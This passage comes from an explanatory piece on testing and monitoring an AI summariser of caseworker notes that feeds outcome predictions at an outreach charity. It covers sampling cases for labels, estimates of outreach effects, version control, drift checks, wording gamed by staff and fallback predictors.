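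σ / *e*

where σ is the spread of outcomes among similar clients with the same amount of outreach, and *e* is the chance that such a client receives that amount. Suppose one client has a spread of 1.0 and had a 20% chance of receiving that much outreach, so the ratio is 5. Another has a spread of 0.5 and a 50% chance, which gives a ratio of 1. The first client should be five times as likely to get an expert label. The final calculation adjusts for these unequal chances, so that unusual clients do not dominate the result.

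The researchers tested the design on housing placements whose outcomes they already knew. It needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision, depending on the method and budget. But when they analysed the exact number of contacts instead of comparing two groups, the design did about as well as random selection on the charity's data.

The design is meant for estimating causal effects, such as how much extra outreach helps clients on average. It does not choose the labels that would most improve a prediction for Teresa. If a charity reused the labels to measure a summariser's error rate, it would have to adjust for clients' unequal chances of selection, or unusual clients would count too much.

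Nwankwo and colleagues used the progress scale to estimate such an effect, comparing clients who had 16 or more contacts in six months with clients who had one or two. More outreach raised clients' furthest later progress by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on the method, though the lowest estimate could be due to chance. Going from 3–15 contacts to 16 or more made little difference. The researchers treated the fine-tuned model's progress scores as correct, but the model still scores notes with more progress too low, so the true effects may differ.

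### Keeping the test valid in daily use

A test result applies only to the summariser that was tested, so the organisation should keep the model version, the prompt, the settings and any software that cleans the notes unchanged. Replacing the model can change what reaches the output, even when everything else stays the same. In the study of AI text in hospital records, Liu and colleagues used a second model to insert the unconfirmed diagnoses. The same reading model then repeated 10.2% of those related to the patient's main illness, compared with 24.6% when the first model inserted them. The second model's additions were shorter, which seems to explain most of the drop.

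Staff should store each summary with the notes behind it, the cut-off date, the model version, the prompt and the resulting score. If a client asks why she ranked low on a list, staff can then check whether the summary left out something relevant, such as a hospital stay. If a caseworker corrects a mistake in a note, staff can also find and replace every summary that used the old text.

Any change to the system calls for a new test on the same past cases, because the predictor may need retraining or new cut-offs. Even small changes need testing, since their effect can't be known in advance. When TRACE, the tool that removes repeated text, deleted passages of at least 25 or 75 characters instead of 50, AUROC for severe bleeding after childbirth stayed between 0.745 and 0.751, so that setting mattered little.

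Outcomes such as housing can take two years to appear, so the organisation also needs earlier warnings. It can summarise the same set of old notes every month and look for unexpected changes in the summaries. It can also track the length of new summaries and how often they mention important facts. If the share of the north team's summaries that mention a hospital stay fell from 18% to 12%, someone should find out whether the clients, the notes or the summariser had changed.

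People may change how they write once a model uses their notes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues worry that doctors could learn which wording produces the prediction they want, for example to justify a more expensive treatment. An outreach worker who noticed that "signed application" raised clients' scores might start using the phrase more loosely. Checking such phrases against the documents on file would help detect this.

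When a summary fails a check, the system should fall back to a prediction from the structured record. This requires a separate predictor trained on the record alone, because one trained with summaries may treat a missing summary as a sign that nothing has happened to the client. The two predictors' scores also need to be comparable, because their clients will appear on the same list. In the outreach audit, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate without summaries as with them, so falling back would have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

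Staff should record how often the system falls back to predicting without a summary for each group. If summaries of long files fail the test most often, the clients with the most complicated histories will get predictions made without those histories. A caseworker may need to read these clients' notes in full.
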